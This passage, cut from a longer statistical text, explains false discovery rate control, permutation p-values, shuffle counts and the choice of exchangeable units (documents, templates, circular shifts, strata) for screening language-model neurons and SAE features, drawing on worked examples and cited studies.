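
The r cancels. A longer list gives a unit without the property a better chance of getting in, but each false discovery then makes up a smaller share of the list. The contribution is q/m whatever the other p-values are, and adding it up over the m₀ units gives

FDR = q m₀/m.

In the example with 10,000 real effects, m₀/m is 0.99, so the FDR is 4.95%. This agrees with the estimate of about 380 false discoveries in a list of about 7,700.

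The proof relies on independence to treat p_i as uniform once R_i is fixed. Benjamini and Hochberg note that the p-values of units with the property may depend on each other in any way. Neurons in the same network are usually correlated, so the step that relies on independence does not apply to them directly.

The proof uses uniformity only to obtain the probability qr/m. If the p-value of a unit without the property falls below each threshold t with probability at most t, the unit contributes at most q/m to the FDR, and the FDR is at most qm₀/m. Under independence, p-values that tend to be too large therefore reduce power but preserve this bound. Permutation p-values with the added 1 meet the condition on t for any number of shuffles, but the plain proportion b/B does not.

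The condition must hold at every threshold, so a high average p-value is not enough. If the p-value of a unit without the property is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, its average is 0.9, but the procedure would still report a tenth of these units at any q.

### When no neuron has the property

Under the global null, the FDR equals the FWER, because every discovery is false. Since m₀ = m, the proof shows that both are exactly q if the p-values are independent and uniform. For example, with two tests, BH reports something if either p-value is at most q/2, which has probability q − q²/4, or if both lie between q/2 and q, which has probability q²/4. These probabilities sum to q.

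Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, objects that the FDR looks low in this case only because most lists are empty. He prefers the positive false discovery rate, which averages the share of false discoveries over non-empty lists only. Under the global null this rate is always 100%, so no procedure can keep it below q in every case. In a screen with many strong effects, the list is almost never empty, so the two rates are nearly the same.

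Empty lists occur in practice. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, tested whether language models write better database and Python code when they first write out their reasoning. BH reported none of the 252 comparisons between prompts that changed this visible reasoning and prompts for direct answers. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, up to about 13 could be expected to pass by chance. Each comparison used 304 questions and could have missed a small effect, so the empty list doesn't show that the prompts have no effect. In a separate set of 756 tests, BH reported a single result. Its p-value must have been at most q/756, so Bonferroni would have reported it too.

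### Estimating how many neurons lack the property

BH keeps the FDR at qπ₀, where π₀ = m₀/m is the share of neurons without the property. This is lower than the level q that the researcher asked for. If half of the neurons have the property, BH at q = 0.05 has an FDR of 0.025. A researcher who knew π₀ could run BH at q/π₀ and report more neurons while keeping the FDR at q.

Storey estimates this share from the large p-values. Units with the property tend to have small p-values, so most p-values above a cutoff λ, such as 0.5, come from units without it. A share 1 − λ of those units should fall above λ, which gives

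π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m).

In the ten-neuron example with λ = 0.5, two p-values are above λ, so π̂₀ = 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4. Some neurons with the property may also have p-values above λ, which makes the estimate too high on average. An overestimate is safe because it makes the screen stricter.

Multiplying each BH-adjusted p-value by π̂₀ gives an estimated q-value. A neuron's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would be reported. In the example, the sixth neuron's q-value is 0.4 × 0.052 = 0.021, so a screen at 0.05 reports six neurons instead of five.

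The gain can be large, but it depends on how many real effects there are. Storey and Tibshirani reanalysed the breast tumour data with 3,170 genes and estimated that 67% of them did not differ between the two types of tumour. At a level of 0.05, q-values select 160 genes and BH selects 88. Storey also simulated 1,000 independent tests and compared the two methods at the same estimated FDR. When 10% of the units lacked an effect, his method found 37% of the real effects and BH found 7%. When 90% lacked one, his method still found 37%, but BH found 34%. If only a few hundred neurons in a million could have a property, the gain is almost zero.

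A unit's q-value describes the whole list down to that unit, including the stronger ones above it, and is not the probability that this particular unit is a false discovery. In the tumour data, raising the level from 0.05 to 0.07 lengthens the list from 160 genes to 231. The expected number of false discoveries rises from 8 to about 16, so roughly 11% of the 71 added genes are expected to be false, even though each has a q-value of 0.07 or less.

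Storey and Tibshirani also argue that researchers can look at all the q-values before choosing a level. They show that, with very many tests and only weak dependence, the estimated q-values err on the high side simultaneously for all but the smallest p-values. That result does not cover a screen of ten neurons, or one in which the activity of large groups of neurons rises and falls together, so choosing the level in advance is safer in those cases.

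### When the estimate fails

The estimate of π₀ is unreliable with few tests. If the cutoff λ is 0.9 in the ten-neuron example, no p-values lie above it, so π̂₀ = 0 and every q-value is zero. The screen then reports all ten neurons, including the one with p = 0.88. *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* found that, in simulations with few tests, estimates of π₀ varied widely between repetitions and were often biased.

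*Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* describes a trade-off in choosing the cutoff λ. A low cutoff makes the estimate too high because it includes more units with the property, while a high cutoff makes the estimate noisy because it leaves few p-values to count. Storey and Tibshirani compute the estimate for many values of λ, fit a smooth curve, and use the curve's value at λ = 1.

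Adding 1 to the count of p-values above λ prevents an estimate of zero. It also restores an exact guarantee for independent p-values, as long as λ is fixed in advance and the screen reports only units with p ≤ λ. Setting such a unit's p-value to 0 doesn't change the count above λ, so the leave-one-out argument still works. If W_i of the other p-values are above λ, the expected contribution of a unit without the property is at most the average of

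q(1 − λ) / (1 + W_i).

W_i includes every unit with a p-value above λ among the other m₀ − 1 units without the property. Each of these m₀ − 1 p-values is above λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so the average is at most q/m₀ by a standard bound for the binomial distribution. Summing over the m₀ units gives an FDR of at most q. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) extends the proof to certain rules that choose λ from the data.

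The estimate also depends on the shape of the p-value distribution. *Error estimates for the analysis of differential expression from RNA-seq count data* describes gene counts that produce a spike of p-values at 1, and spreads the spike out before estimating π₀. SAE features can cause the same problem. If a feature never fires on the prompts, every shuffled score ties with the real one, so p = 1. If 60% of the features in a screen never fire, they alone raise π̂₀ to 1.2 at λ = 0.5. One-sided tests have a similar effect, because neurons that are less active on harmful prompts get p-values near 1. In both cases the estimate is too high, and if it exceeds 1, capping it at 1 gives the ordinary BH list.

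An estimate that is too low is more dangerous because it loosens the threshold. This can happen when a faulty test gives small p-values to too many neurons without the property. Fewer p-values then remain above λ, which lowers the estimate and further shrinks q-values that were already too small.

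## How many shuffles are needed?

The smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. For a single test at the 0.05 level, 19 shuffles are enough. In a screen of a million neurons, the BH threshold may be far below the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 shuffles. The procedure then selects no neurons, however strongly some respond.

### The resolution limit

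BH reports k neurons only if the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m. No p-value is below 1/(B + 1), so a list of k neurons is possible only if

B + 1 ≥ m/(kq).

If K neurons score higher than all of their shuffles, they tie at 1/(B + 1), and BH reports them once B + 1 reaches m/(Kq). For the 1,060,864 neurons of Qwen2.5-7B and q = 0.05, this gives:

| Neurons tied at the lowest p-value | Shuffles needed |
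|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 million |
| 100 | 212,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,120 |

With 1,000 shuffles, BH reports either no neurons or at least 21,197. About 1,060 neurons would get the lowest possible p-value by chance, so to reach 21,197, about 20,000 neurons with the property would have to get it too.

In the earlier example, 10,000 neurons had a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and BH reported about 7,700 neurons from exact p-values. With 1,000 shuffles, about 8,600 neurons would show a larger difference in the real data than in every shuffle. BH would need at least 21,197 such neurons to report any, so it would report none. With 10,000 shuffles, it would report about 7,300. An empty list may therefore result from too few shuffles, even when many neurons have a true difference. A researcher can check for this before running the screen by computing m/(q(B + 1)), the length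 of the shortest possible nonempty list.

Using several times the minimum number of shuffles is safer, because the estimated p-value is imprecise when only a few shuffled scores reach the real one. If ten do, its standard error is about a third of its size. *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values* (Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues, 2009) calculates the p-value directly from this count only when the count is at least ten. At the example's BH threshold of 0.00036, an expected count of ten requires about 28,000 shuffles.

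Even 21 million shuffles may be practical when the score is a difference in means. If the matrix product for 1,000 shuffles takes one second, 21 million take about six hours. That many shuffles would be impractical for a score that requires training a new classifier after each one. A small set of prompts also limits how small a p-value can be, regardless of computing power. Thirteen prompts of each kind can be split in only 10.4 million ways, so a single strongly responding neuron in Qwen2.5-7B could not pass even if the researcher tried every split.

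### Ranking neurons against each other

The smallest possible p-value can also depend on the number of neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables. The study used emergency department records with four outcomes to predict, and diagnostic codes as the concepts. The model has 12 layers with 192 neurons each, or N = 2,304 in total.

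They computed two p-values for each pair of a neuron and a concept. The first, for saliency, is the share of neurons whose activations carry at least as much information about the concept as this neuron's. The second, for selectivity, measures how far the neuron favours this concept over the others. To correct for running two tests on every pair, they multiplied the smaller p-value by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and C is the number of concepts.

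The saliency p-value is a rank divided by N. The best neuron gets 1/N, and multiplying by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. No neuron can pass on saliency, however closely it follows the concept. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the ranking costs power and that selectivity effectively decides the result. For each task they reported the pair with the best balance of the two measures:

| Outcome to predict | Concept | Saliency rank among 2,304 neurons | Selectivity (0 to 1) | Corrected p-value |
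|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the last row has the highest possible saliency and a corrected p-value of 1. The two significant results depend on the selectivity test, which assumes that a neuron's saliency scores for different concepts are independent and follow the same distribution. Diagnoses that tend to occur together would violate that assumption.

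Studying a larger model would not help, because 1/N falls in the same proportion as the correction 2NC rises. A top rank is also weak evidence against chance, because some neuron always comes first, even if the concept labels are random. Shuffling the labels across patients would avoid both problems. The lowest possible p-value would then depend on the number of shuffles, B, which the researcher can raise without adding tests.

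### Pooling shuffled scores

One way to get smaller p-values from the same shuffles is to compare each neuron with the shuffled scores of all neurons. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, developed this approach for a study with only eight samples. They measured the activity of about 6,800 genes in irradiated and unirradiated cells from two cell lines, and only 36 relabelings of the samples kept the cell lines balanced. When they applied BH to p-values computed separately for each gene, it selected either no genes or 300, depending on how they defined the p-value.

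Tusher and colleagues set a cutoff for all genes and counted how many passed it. With the real labels 46 genes passed, and with shuffled labels an average of 8.4 did, so they estimated the false discovery rate as 8.4/46, or 18%. A laboratory check of 11 of the selected genes contradicted the result for one of them. The 18% is an estimate for this list, and they did not prove that such estimates match the true rate in general.

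The same idea gives p-values for BH. A neuron's pooled p-value is

p = (1 + number of all mB shuffled scores at least as large as its own) / (mB + 1).

For Qwen2.5-7B, 20 shuffles produce 21 million pooled scores, enough in principle for BH to report a single neuron. In practice, 20 shuffles are too few, because all neurons share the same shuffles and one unusual shuffle can give thousands of correlated neurons high scores at once.

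Pooling assumes chance produces the same distribution of scores for every neuron. Suppose 1% of the neurons are noisy, meaning their chance scores have twice the spread of the rest, and all the distributions are normal. A noisy neuron that should get p = 0.001 then gets 0.00001, which is a hundred times too small. An ordinary neuron with the same score also gets 0.00001, although its own shuffles would give about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The expected number of false positives over the whole network can still be right, but nearly all of them will be noisy neurons.

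Studentising the scores reduces these differences, because the chance distributions of studentised scores all approach the standard normal in large samples. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) finds that shuffling is more accurate than the normal approximation when informative observations are sparse, because it reproduces the skewed and uneven distributions that result. An SAE feature that fires on five prompts out of 400 has such sparse data, so its p-value is better estimated from its own shuffles than from shuffles pooled across features that mostly fire more often.

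Tusher and colleagues had a related problem with low-activity genes, whose small standard errors inflated their scores. They added a constant to every standard error, chosen to make the spread of the scores as even as possible across genes. Without the constant, the estimated false discovery rate at the same setting was 28% instead of 18%. When the AUROC is computed without ties, pooling needs no extra assumption.

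### Fitting a curve to the tail

Another remedy keeps each neuron's shuffles separate but fits a smooth curve to the highest of them, then reads the p-value off the curve. Knijnenburg and colleagues use the generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the upper tail of many distributions beyond a high enough threshold. They start with the 250 highest shuffled scores and test whether the curve fits. If it doesn't, they drop the lowest ten and try again. If the real score exceeds the threshold by y, the p-value is

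p = (n/B) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where n is the number of shuffled scores above the threshold, σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. The first factor is the probability of passing the threshold, and the second is the probability of going on to exceed it by y.

How many shuffles the fitted curve saves depends on the shape of the tail. In simulations with a true p-value of 0.00001, the plain count needed about 260,000 shuffles to usually estimate it within a factor of three. The fitted curve needed 62,000 for normally distributed scores and 14,000 for scores from a heavier-tailed F distribution. A difference in means over 400 prompts is usually close to normal, so a researcher can expect to need about a quarter as many shuffles. At a true p-value of 10⁻⁹, even a million shuffles were not enough for normal scores. The threshold for reporting a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is about 5 ×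 10⁻⁸, where the curve must extrapolate far beyond the scores it was fitted to.

The fitted curve can also give p-values of zero, which adding 1 prevents. If ξ is negative, the fitted distribution ends at y = −σ/ξ, and any real score beyond that point gets p = 0. This happens mainly when the tail is light, like the normal distribution's. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* compared several shortcuts and recommended the tail fit for general use, but left this problem open, according to Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*.

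Peschel and colleagues force the end of the fitted curve to lie slightly beyond the real score. This guarantees a positive p-value, but its size depends partly on the margin between the two. Too small a margin makes the calculation unstable, and too large a margin inflates the p-value. They set the margin with a formula whose constants they tuned in simulations. For a neuron whose real score is far beyond all its shuffles, the result is therefore a reasonable estimate of a very small p-value, but it lacks the exact guarantee of the counted p-value.

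### Stopping early

Most neurons in a screen clearly won't make the list, and a few shuffles are enough to show this. In 1991, Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed a rule for stopping early. The researcher chooses a number h in advance, such as 10, and keeps shuffling until h shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. If this takes t shuffles, the p-value is h/t.

The rank argument for the ordinary p-value applies here too. The new p-value is at most h/t exactly when fewer than h of the first t − 1 shuffled scores reach the real score. For a neuron without the property, this happens with probability h/t.

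With a maximum of B shuffles, such a neuron needs about h(1 + ln(B/h)) shuffles on average. For h = 10 and a maximum of 21 million, that is about 160. When shuffling stops for a neuron, the researcher drops its column from the activation matrix. Sandve, Ferkingstad and Nygård (2011), in *Sequential Monte Carlo multiple testing*, apply sequential shuffling to a whole set of tests, adding shuffles in rounds and recalculating the false discovery rate after each round.

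The neurons with the strongest responses save nothing under Besag and Clifford's rule, because few of their shuffled scores ever reach the real one. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, solve this with a p-value that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. Suppose that after t shuffles, L of them have reached the real score, and L is still below h. In the worst case, the next h − L shuffles would all reach it, and Besag and Clifford's rule would then stop at t + h − L. The researcher can therefore stop now and report

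p = h / (t + h − L).

Further shuffles can only lower this value, so once BH reports a neuron, it will keep reporting it, and the researcher can stop shuffling that neuron. In the example with 10,000 real effects and h = 10, the whole screen would finish after about 28,000 shuffles. With a fixed B, the researcher would have to plan for 21 million shuffles in case only one neuron responded.

Fischer and colleagues reanalysed a brain imaging study that had tested more than 150,000 voxels with 1,000 shuffles each at q = 0.01. BH had selected 62.8% of the voxels, and the new method selected 62.7% with an average of 411 shuffles per voxel. A thousand shuffles were enough only because so many voxels responded. If fewer than about 10% had responded, the original study could not have reported any. In a comparison of 54,591 genes between two kinds of fat tissue, using a fixed number of shuffles took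 three and a half days and selected 56.4% of the genes, while the new method took three and a half minutes and selected 56.9%.

The p-value for each neuron needs no extra assumption, but the proofs for BH do. They cover independent neurons and one form of positive dependence, and they assume separate shuffles for each neuron. The proofs don't cover a screen that uses one matrix product for all neurons, because the neurons then share shuffles. Methods that control the error rate under any dependence, such as Holm's, keep their guarantee when neurons share shuffles.

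### INTENSE and the case for a fixed threshold

In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) combine early stopping with a fitted curve to screen biological neurons. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus of 16 mice over 64 sessions and tested each neuron against 17 aspects of behaviour, such as position, speed and contact with an object. The score is mutual information, which is zero only if activity and behaviour are independent. To find the scores expected by chance, they shifted the behaviour in time relative to the neural activity, and they call each shift a shuffle.

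The first stage uses 100 shuffles and keeps a neuron-behaviour pair only if its real score exceeds every shuffled score. The second stage uses up to 10,000 more shuffles. These recordings allowed only about 2,400 or 3,600 distinct shifts, so counting the shuffles that reached the real score could not have given a p-value much below 0.0003. Pospelov and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the shuffled scores to estimate smaller p-values. They accepted a pair if the fitted p-value was below 0.001, no more than four shuffles reached the real score, and the real score exceeded the shuffled average by more than 0.04 bits. They also excluded most pairs in which the neuron was less active during the behaviour.

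The fitted curve typically gave a p-value of 1.1% at the score that 1% of the shuffles exceeded. This agreement suggests that the curve fits the body of the distribution, but it can't confirm the curve at the much smaller p-values where the fit is needed.

Pospelov and colleagues measured the error rate of the whole procedure on data with no true relationships. They shifted all the behaviour in a session by at least a quarter of the recording, paired one mouse's neurons with a different mouse's behaviour, and simulated neurons without any selectivity. The condition p < 0.001 should let through one pair per thousand, but in the three tests it let through 5.1, 6.4 and 3.4 per thousand, respectively. The main reason is that the procedure picks the time delay with the highest real score and does not repeat this search for each shuffle. With the delay fixed at zero, the rates were 1.4, 1.8 and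 0.8 per thousand. With the delay search, adding the requirement of 0.04 bits reduced the rates to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.06 per thousand. From the first two of these reduced rates, they estimate that 2–3% of their 9,598 accepted pairs are false.

They did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons. They argue that a family-wise correction becomes much stricter as the number of behaviours grows and also depends on the number of neurons in a session. The same relationship between a neuron and a behaviour could therefore pass in a small session and fail in a large one.

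This objection is fair against the Bonferroni correction, whose threshold is q/m, but much weaker against BH, whose threshold is Kq/m for a list of K pairs. If a session has twice as many neurons and the same share of them respond, both K and m double and the threshold stays the same. Fischer and colleagues likewise observe that the number of shuffles their method needs depends on the share of tests with strong evidence, and hardly at all on the number of tests.

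The BH threshold changes with the share of responding neurons, as it must to keep the false discovery rate below q. A researcher who wants the same threshold in every session can run BH once on the pairs from all sessions.

The delay search made the p-values several times too small. Repeating the search for every shuffle would correct them, but BH would not have. The INTENSE software offers BH as an option, but applies it only across the pairs that reach the second stage. These pairs have already scored higher than 100 shuffles, so even those without a true relationship tend to have small p-values, and m should remain the number of pairs tested at the start. Measuring the errors directly is a reasonable substitute for a correction in these recordings, but a researcher who uses the same thresholds on other data would have to repeat the measurement.

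## What exactly should be shuffled?

A permutation p-value is reliable only if the shuffles produce the scores that chance would have produced. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) describes a permutation test as a check on whether there is anything special about the order of the observations. The researcher decides what counts as an observation, and that choice determines the null hypothesis. Shuffling tokens, shuffling whole documents and randomising the network's weights instead of the labels each test a different hypothesis.

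The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't correct for a bad choice of what to shuffle, because it takes the p-values as given. If the shuffles destroy structure in the real data, the shuffled scores usually vary too little, and the p-values are too small for many neurons at once.

### Tokens and documents

Suppose a researcher looks for neurons that respond to legal text and records activations on 200 legal documents and 200 others, each 100 tokens long. The researcher should shuffle the labels of the 400 documents rather than those of the 40,000 individual tokens, because each label belongs to a whole document. Tokens in the same document share a topic and an author, so a neuron's activations on them tend to be similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal of an SAE feature persists over later tokens and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

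Let ρ be the correlation between a neuron's activations on two tokens of the same document, and σ² the variance of a single activation. The sum of n activations contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so the document's mean has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor in the second bracket is 10.9. Shuffling tokens scatters each document across both groups, which removes the correlation and leaves a variance of about σ²/n. The real difference in means therefore has 10.9 times the variance of the shuffled differences, or 3.3 times their standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects when the score is more than 1.96 shuffled standard deviations from zero, which is only 0.59 standard deviations of the real difference. A neuron that has nothing to do with legal text exceeds that threshold 55% of the time.

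A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because about 10% of such neurons would still pass at the Bonferroni threshold for Qwen2.5-7B. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does worse, because its threshold loosens as the list grows. If the neurons were independent and none had the property, the procedure at q = 0.05 would report about half of the network.

Shuffling the labels of whole documents fixes this, since all tokens in a document then get the same label. The researcher averages each neuron's activations over each document, which leaves 400 rows in the activation matrix, and then proceeds as before. If the documents are independent, the argument for the permutation p-value applies to them exactly.

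The two shuffles can give very different p-values. Suppose an SAE feature fires on every token of one legal contract and nowhere else. Its 100 active tokens all have the same label, so shuffling tokens gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰. Shuffling documents gives 1/2, since the contract is equally likely to be assigned to either group. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) avoids a similar error when it compares the vocabulary of two sets of documents. It applies Welch's test to each term's per-document frequencies, so a term concentrated in one unusual document has a large variance and does not pass the test.

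Shuffling whole documents leaves a smaller effective sample. The 20,000 legal tokens carry about as much information on the mean as 1,835 independent ones. Making documents longer adds little, since 100 tokens from one document carry as much information as 9.2 independent tokens, 1,000 carry as much as 9.9, and the limit at any length is 1/ρ = 10. Adding documents of the same length increases the effective sample in proportion to their number. It also increases the number of possible splits, which determines how small a p-value can get. With ten documents of each kind there are 184,756 splits, and no neuron in Qwen2.5-7B could pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure unless at least 115 tied at the lowest possible p-value. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of correlated tokens by recording only the last token of each prompt.

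### Templates, paraphrases and repeated samples

Prompts can depend on each other in the same way. Nadaf treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer generated from it as a single unit, which in one experiment reduces 5,200 answers to 8 units. Counting the answers separately would shrink the standard error without changing the estimate, so the mistake is hard to see in the results. The data support one of Nadaf's conclusions, that the effect is no larger than 0.4 standard deviations, when the units are the 195 test items, but not when they are the 75 prompts those items come from.

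*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists the same error among the threats to psychological studies of language models, giving the example of 1,000 completions analysed as 1,000 independent participants. Running an identical prompt many times is an extreme case. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and in what order. Three of their four ordering rules allow only one prompt for each count, so repeating that prompt gives no information about other prompts. When they compared methods for selecting attention heads, they gave a confidence interval only for the random ordering.

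Templates are a common source of dependence in neuron screens. Suppose 200 harmful prompts come from five sentence templates and 200 benign prompts from five others. A neuron that responds to the wording of one template responds to all 40 prompts made from that template, so the template is the unit to shuffle. There are only 252 ways to split ten templates into two groups of five, which limits how low a p-value can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 84,000 neurons would have to reach the lowest possible p-value before the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could report any.

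*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model's behaviour changes during training, had only three or four template groups. It computed uncertainty intervals by resampling templates, then items within them. Those intervals are unreliable with so few groups, so it also reports intervals from resampling items alone. *TokEval* (2026) compares 39 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Many are variants of each other, so it groups them into 31 families, averages the results within each family, and shuffles the families. It skips any analysis with fewer than five families.

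A better design uses every template for both harmful and benign requests, and the researcher shuffles labels only within each template. With ten templates and 20 prompts of each kind per template, there are about 10¹¹¹ possible splits, so the number of splits is no longer a constraint. The result applies only to these ten templates. To make a claim about templates in general, the researcher still has to treat the template as the unit, for example by computing the harmful-minus-benign difference for each template and flipping the signs of those differences, which gives 1,024 patterns.

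### Drift and circular shifts

Some labels change within a single document or recording, such as whether a token is inside a quotation or how fast an animal is running. Each one therefore has no single label to shuffle. The labels and activations may also both drift slowly, and two unrelated series that drift often appear correlated.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated this with recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. The firing rates of 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording, and 34.7% remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. When Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, 4.9% were significant, as expected. Shuffling the price over time still left 41.5% significant. Most of the effect came from the slow trend in prices, since filtering it out greatly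 reduced the number of significant neurons.

The mistake is to treat each minute as a new observation. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of the whole experiment, so one session is one observation of the drift, however many time points it has. Harris simulated ten drifting neurons and unrelated behaviour over 200 trials, and a standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Testing predictions on held-out trials did not help. The neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation when the held-out trials were chosen at random, and in 54% or 92% of simulations, depending on the type of behaviour, when they were blocks of consecutive trials. A classifier tested on held-out tokens from its own training documents has the same weakness.

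A circular shift is a common remedy. The researcher slides one series along the other by a random amount and moves whatever runs off the end back to the start. This keeps neighbouring values together, so the shifted series drifts almost as the real one does. It fails in several situations:

- A drifting series usually ends at a different value from where it began, so wrapping it around creates a sudden jump. The real series has no such jump. Harris found that the shifted series therefore predicted behaviour less well, which made the p-values too small.
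- A small shift leaves the series nearly aligned. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found that such shifts give chance correlations with an average above zero. Larger shifts avoid this, but recordings shorter than a few minutes allow too few of them.
- If both series follow a trend over the whole recording, shifting one of them removes the match between the trends and makes an unrelated pair look related.

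Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often trends cause false positives. They took pairs of learning agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other, and tested whether one agent's past actions helped to predict the other's next action. All the agents explored less as training went on. Tests using ordinary shuffles falsely found an influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. Tests using circular shifts did so in 100% and 98.2%, respectively.

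Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced these rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. The trend is nearly flat within a block, so the order of the actions there carries little information about it. The method still rejected the null hypothesis for 9.8% of unrelated pairs in a four-learner version of one game. It can also miss a real influence that acts slowly, because the shuffles preserve slow changes.

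Removing the drift beforehand works in simple cases. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent step, so the steps are exchangeable although the values are not. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) uses a permutation test on the steps as its valid control. Harris found that a standard method for removing autocorrelation left some drift in less regular series, which led to too many false positives.

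The safest methods replace an entire label sequence. If the experimenter generated the labels at random, a computer can generate new sequences by the same rule. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a neuron that drops out of a recording after 100 trials, just as the stimulus switches from mostly left to mostly right. The neuron seems to prefer the left, but its activity would correlate equally well with many randomly generated sequences. If the labels were not random, the researcher can swap whole sequences between sessions. Harris advises at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

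For a single session, Harris recommends a linear shift, which compares the middle of one series with stretches of the other shifted by up to N steps in each direction, without wrapping. The p-value is the real alignment's rank among all 2N + 1 alignments, divided by N + 1. This guarantees the error rate if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on absolute time. With N = 19, the method rejected 2.7% and 2.9% of unrelated pairs at the 0.05 level. A series of 1,000 tokens allows at most about 500 steps in each direction, so p can't fall much below 0.002, which is high for a large screen.

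In Meijer's data, 5.6% of neurons were significant when each was compared with prices from 1,000 other periods, and 4.2% were significant with the linear shift. A false discovery rate correction reduced these to 0.07% (about 28 neurons) and zero. Meijer describes the p-value as a plain proportion, without the added 1. Calculated that way, about 40 neurons would get p = 0 by chance, which may explain all 28.

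Exchanging sequences is easy with language models, since a researcher can record activations on thousands of documents. Pairing the labels from one document with the activations from another of the same length preserves the drift in both. It also preserves the effects of token position, which a circular shift would not. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations vary in more and more dimensions as a text goes on, so early and late activations don't follow the same distribution.

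### Length, topic and vocabulary

Even when the researcher shuffles the right units, the test detects any association between a neuron and the label, and harmful prompts may also differ from benign ones in length, topic or wording. Suppose an SAE feature fires at random on 1% of tokens. It fires at least once in 40% of 50-token prompts and in 87% of 200-token prompts. If the harmful prompts are longer, a screen that takes each feature's maximum over the prompt will correctly reject the null hypothesis for this feature, and the researcher will wrongly call it a harm feature. This mistake doesn't count toward the false discovery rate, because the feature's maximum really is associated with the label.

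Zhao and colleagues took their harmful and benign prompts from different collections, so differences in how the prompts were written may partly explain why almost every neuron's activations differed between the two sets.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how far vocabulary explains such results. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 SAE features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The original contrast therefore could not separate a response to reasoning from a response to particular words. This test alone does not rule out a role in reasoning, because a feature could respond to both reasoning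 and a word like "wait".

If the researcher has measured a confounder, they can divide the prompts into strata with similar values of it and shuffle labels only within each stratum. Suppose 150 of 200 harmful prompts are long, but only 50 of 200 benign ones are, and a neuron responds only to length, with activations one standard deviation higher on long prompts. Its mean activation is then about 0.5 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts than on benign ones. Shuffling labels across all 400 prompts gives differences around zero, so p is typically about 0.000004. Shuffling separately among the long and the short prompts keeps 150 harmful labels on long prompts every time, so the shuffled differences are also around 0.5 and the real one is no longer unusual.

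This reduces power somewhat, because comparisons between long and short prompts no longer count. In the example, the loss is about the same as cutting the number of prompts of each kind from 200 to 150. If every harmful prompt were long and every benign one short, shuffling would leave all the labels unchanged and p would always be 1. Such data can't distinguish a neuron that responds to harm from one that responds to length.

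A matched pair is the smallest stratum. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) compares a language model's answers to each question with and without writing errors, and randomly swaps the two versions within each question. Pairing prompts that differ by only a few words holds topic, length and most vocabulary constant, along with properties that nobody thought to measure.

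### Testing with many confounders

Shuffling within strata becomes impractical with several confounders, or with one that takes many values, because strata narrow enough to remove the confounding leave few labels to shuffle. The hypothesis of interest is conditional independence, meaning that among prompts with the same confounder values, the label carries no information about the neuron's activation.

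Ai and Niu cite a result by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that, when the confounders are continuous, a test that keeps its error rate at 5% under every form of conditional independence has at most 5% power against any alternative. Useful tests therefore need assumptions. Some methods shuffle labels only between observations with similar confounders, which assumes that small differences in the confounders do not matter. Others use a model of how the label depends on the confounders to make some shuffles more likely than others, which assumes that the model is accurate.

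Ai and Niu take a different approach and allow ordinary shuffles. In a neuron screen, their method would work as follows:

1. Predict the neuron's activation from the confounders, and keep the prediction errors.
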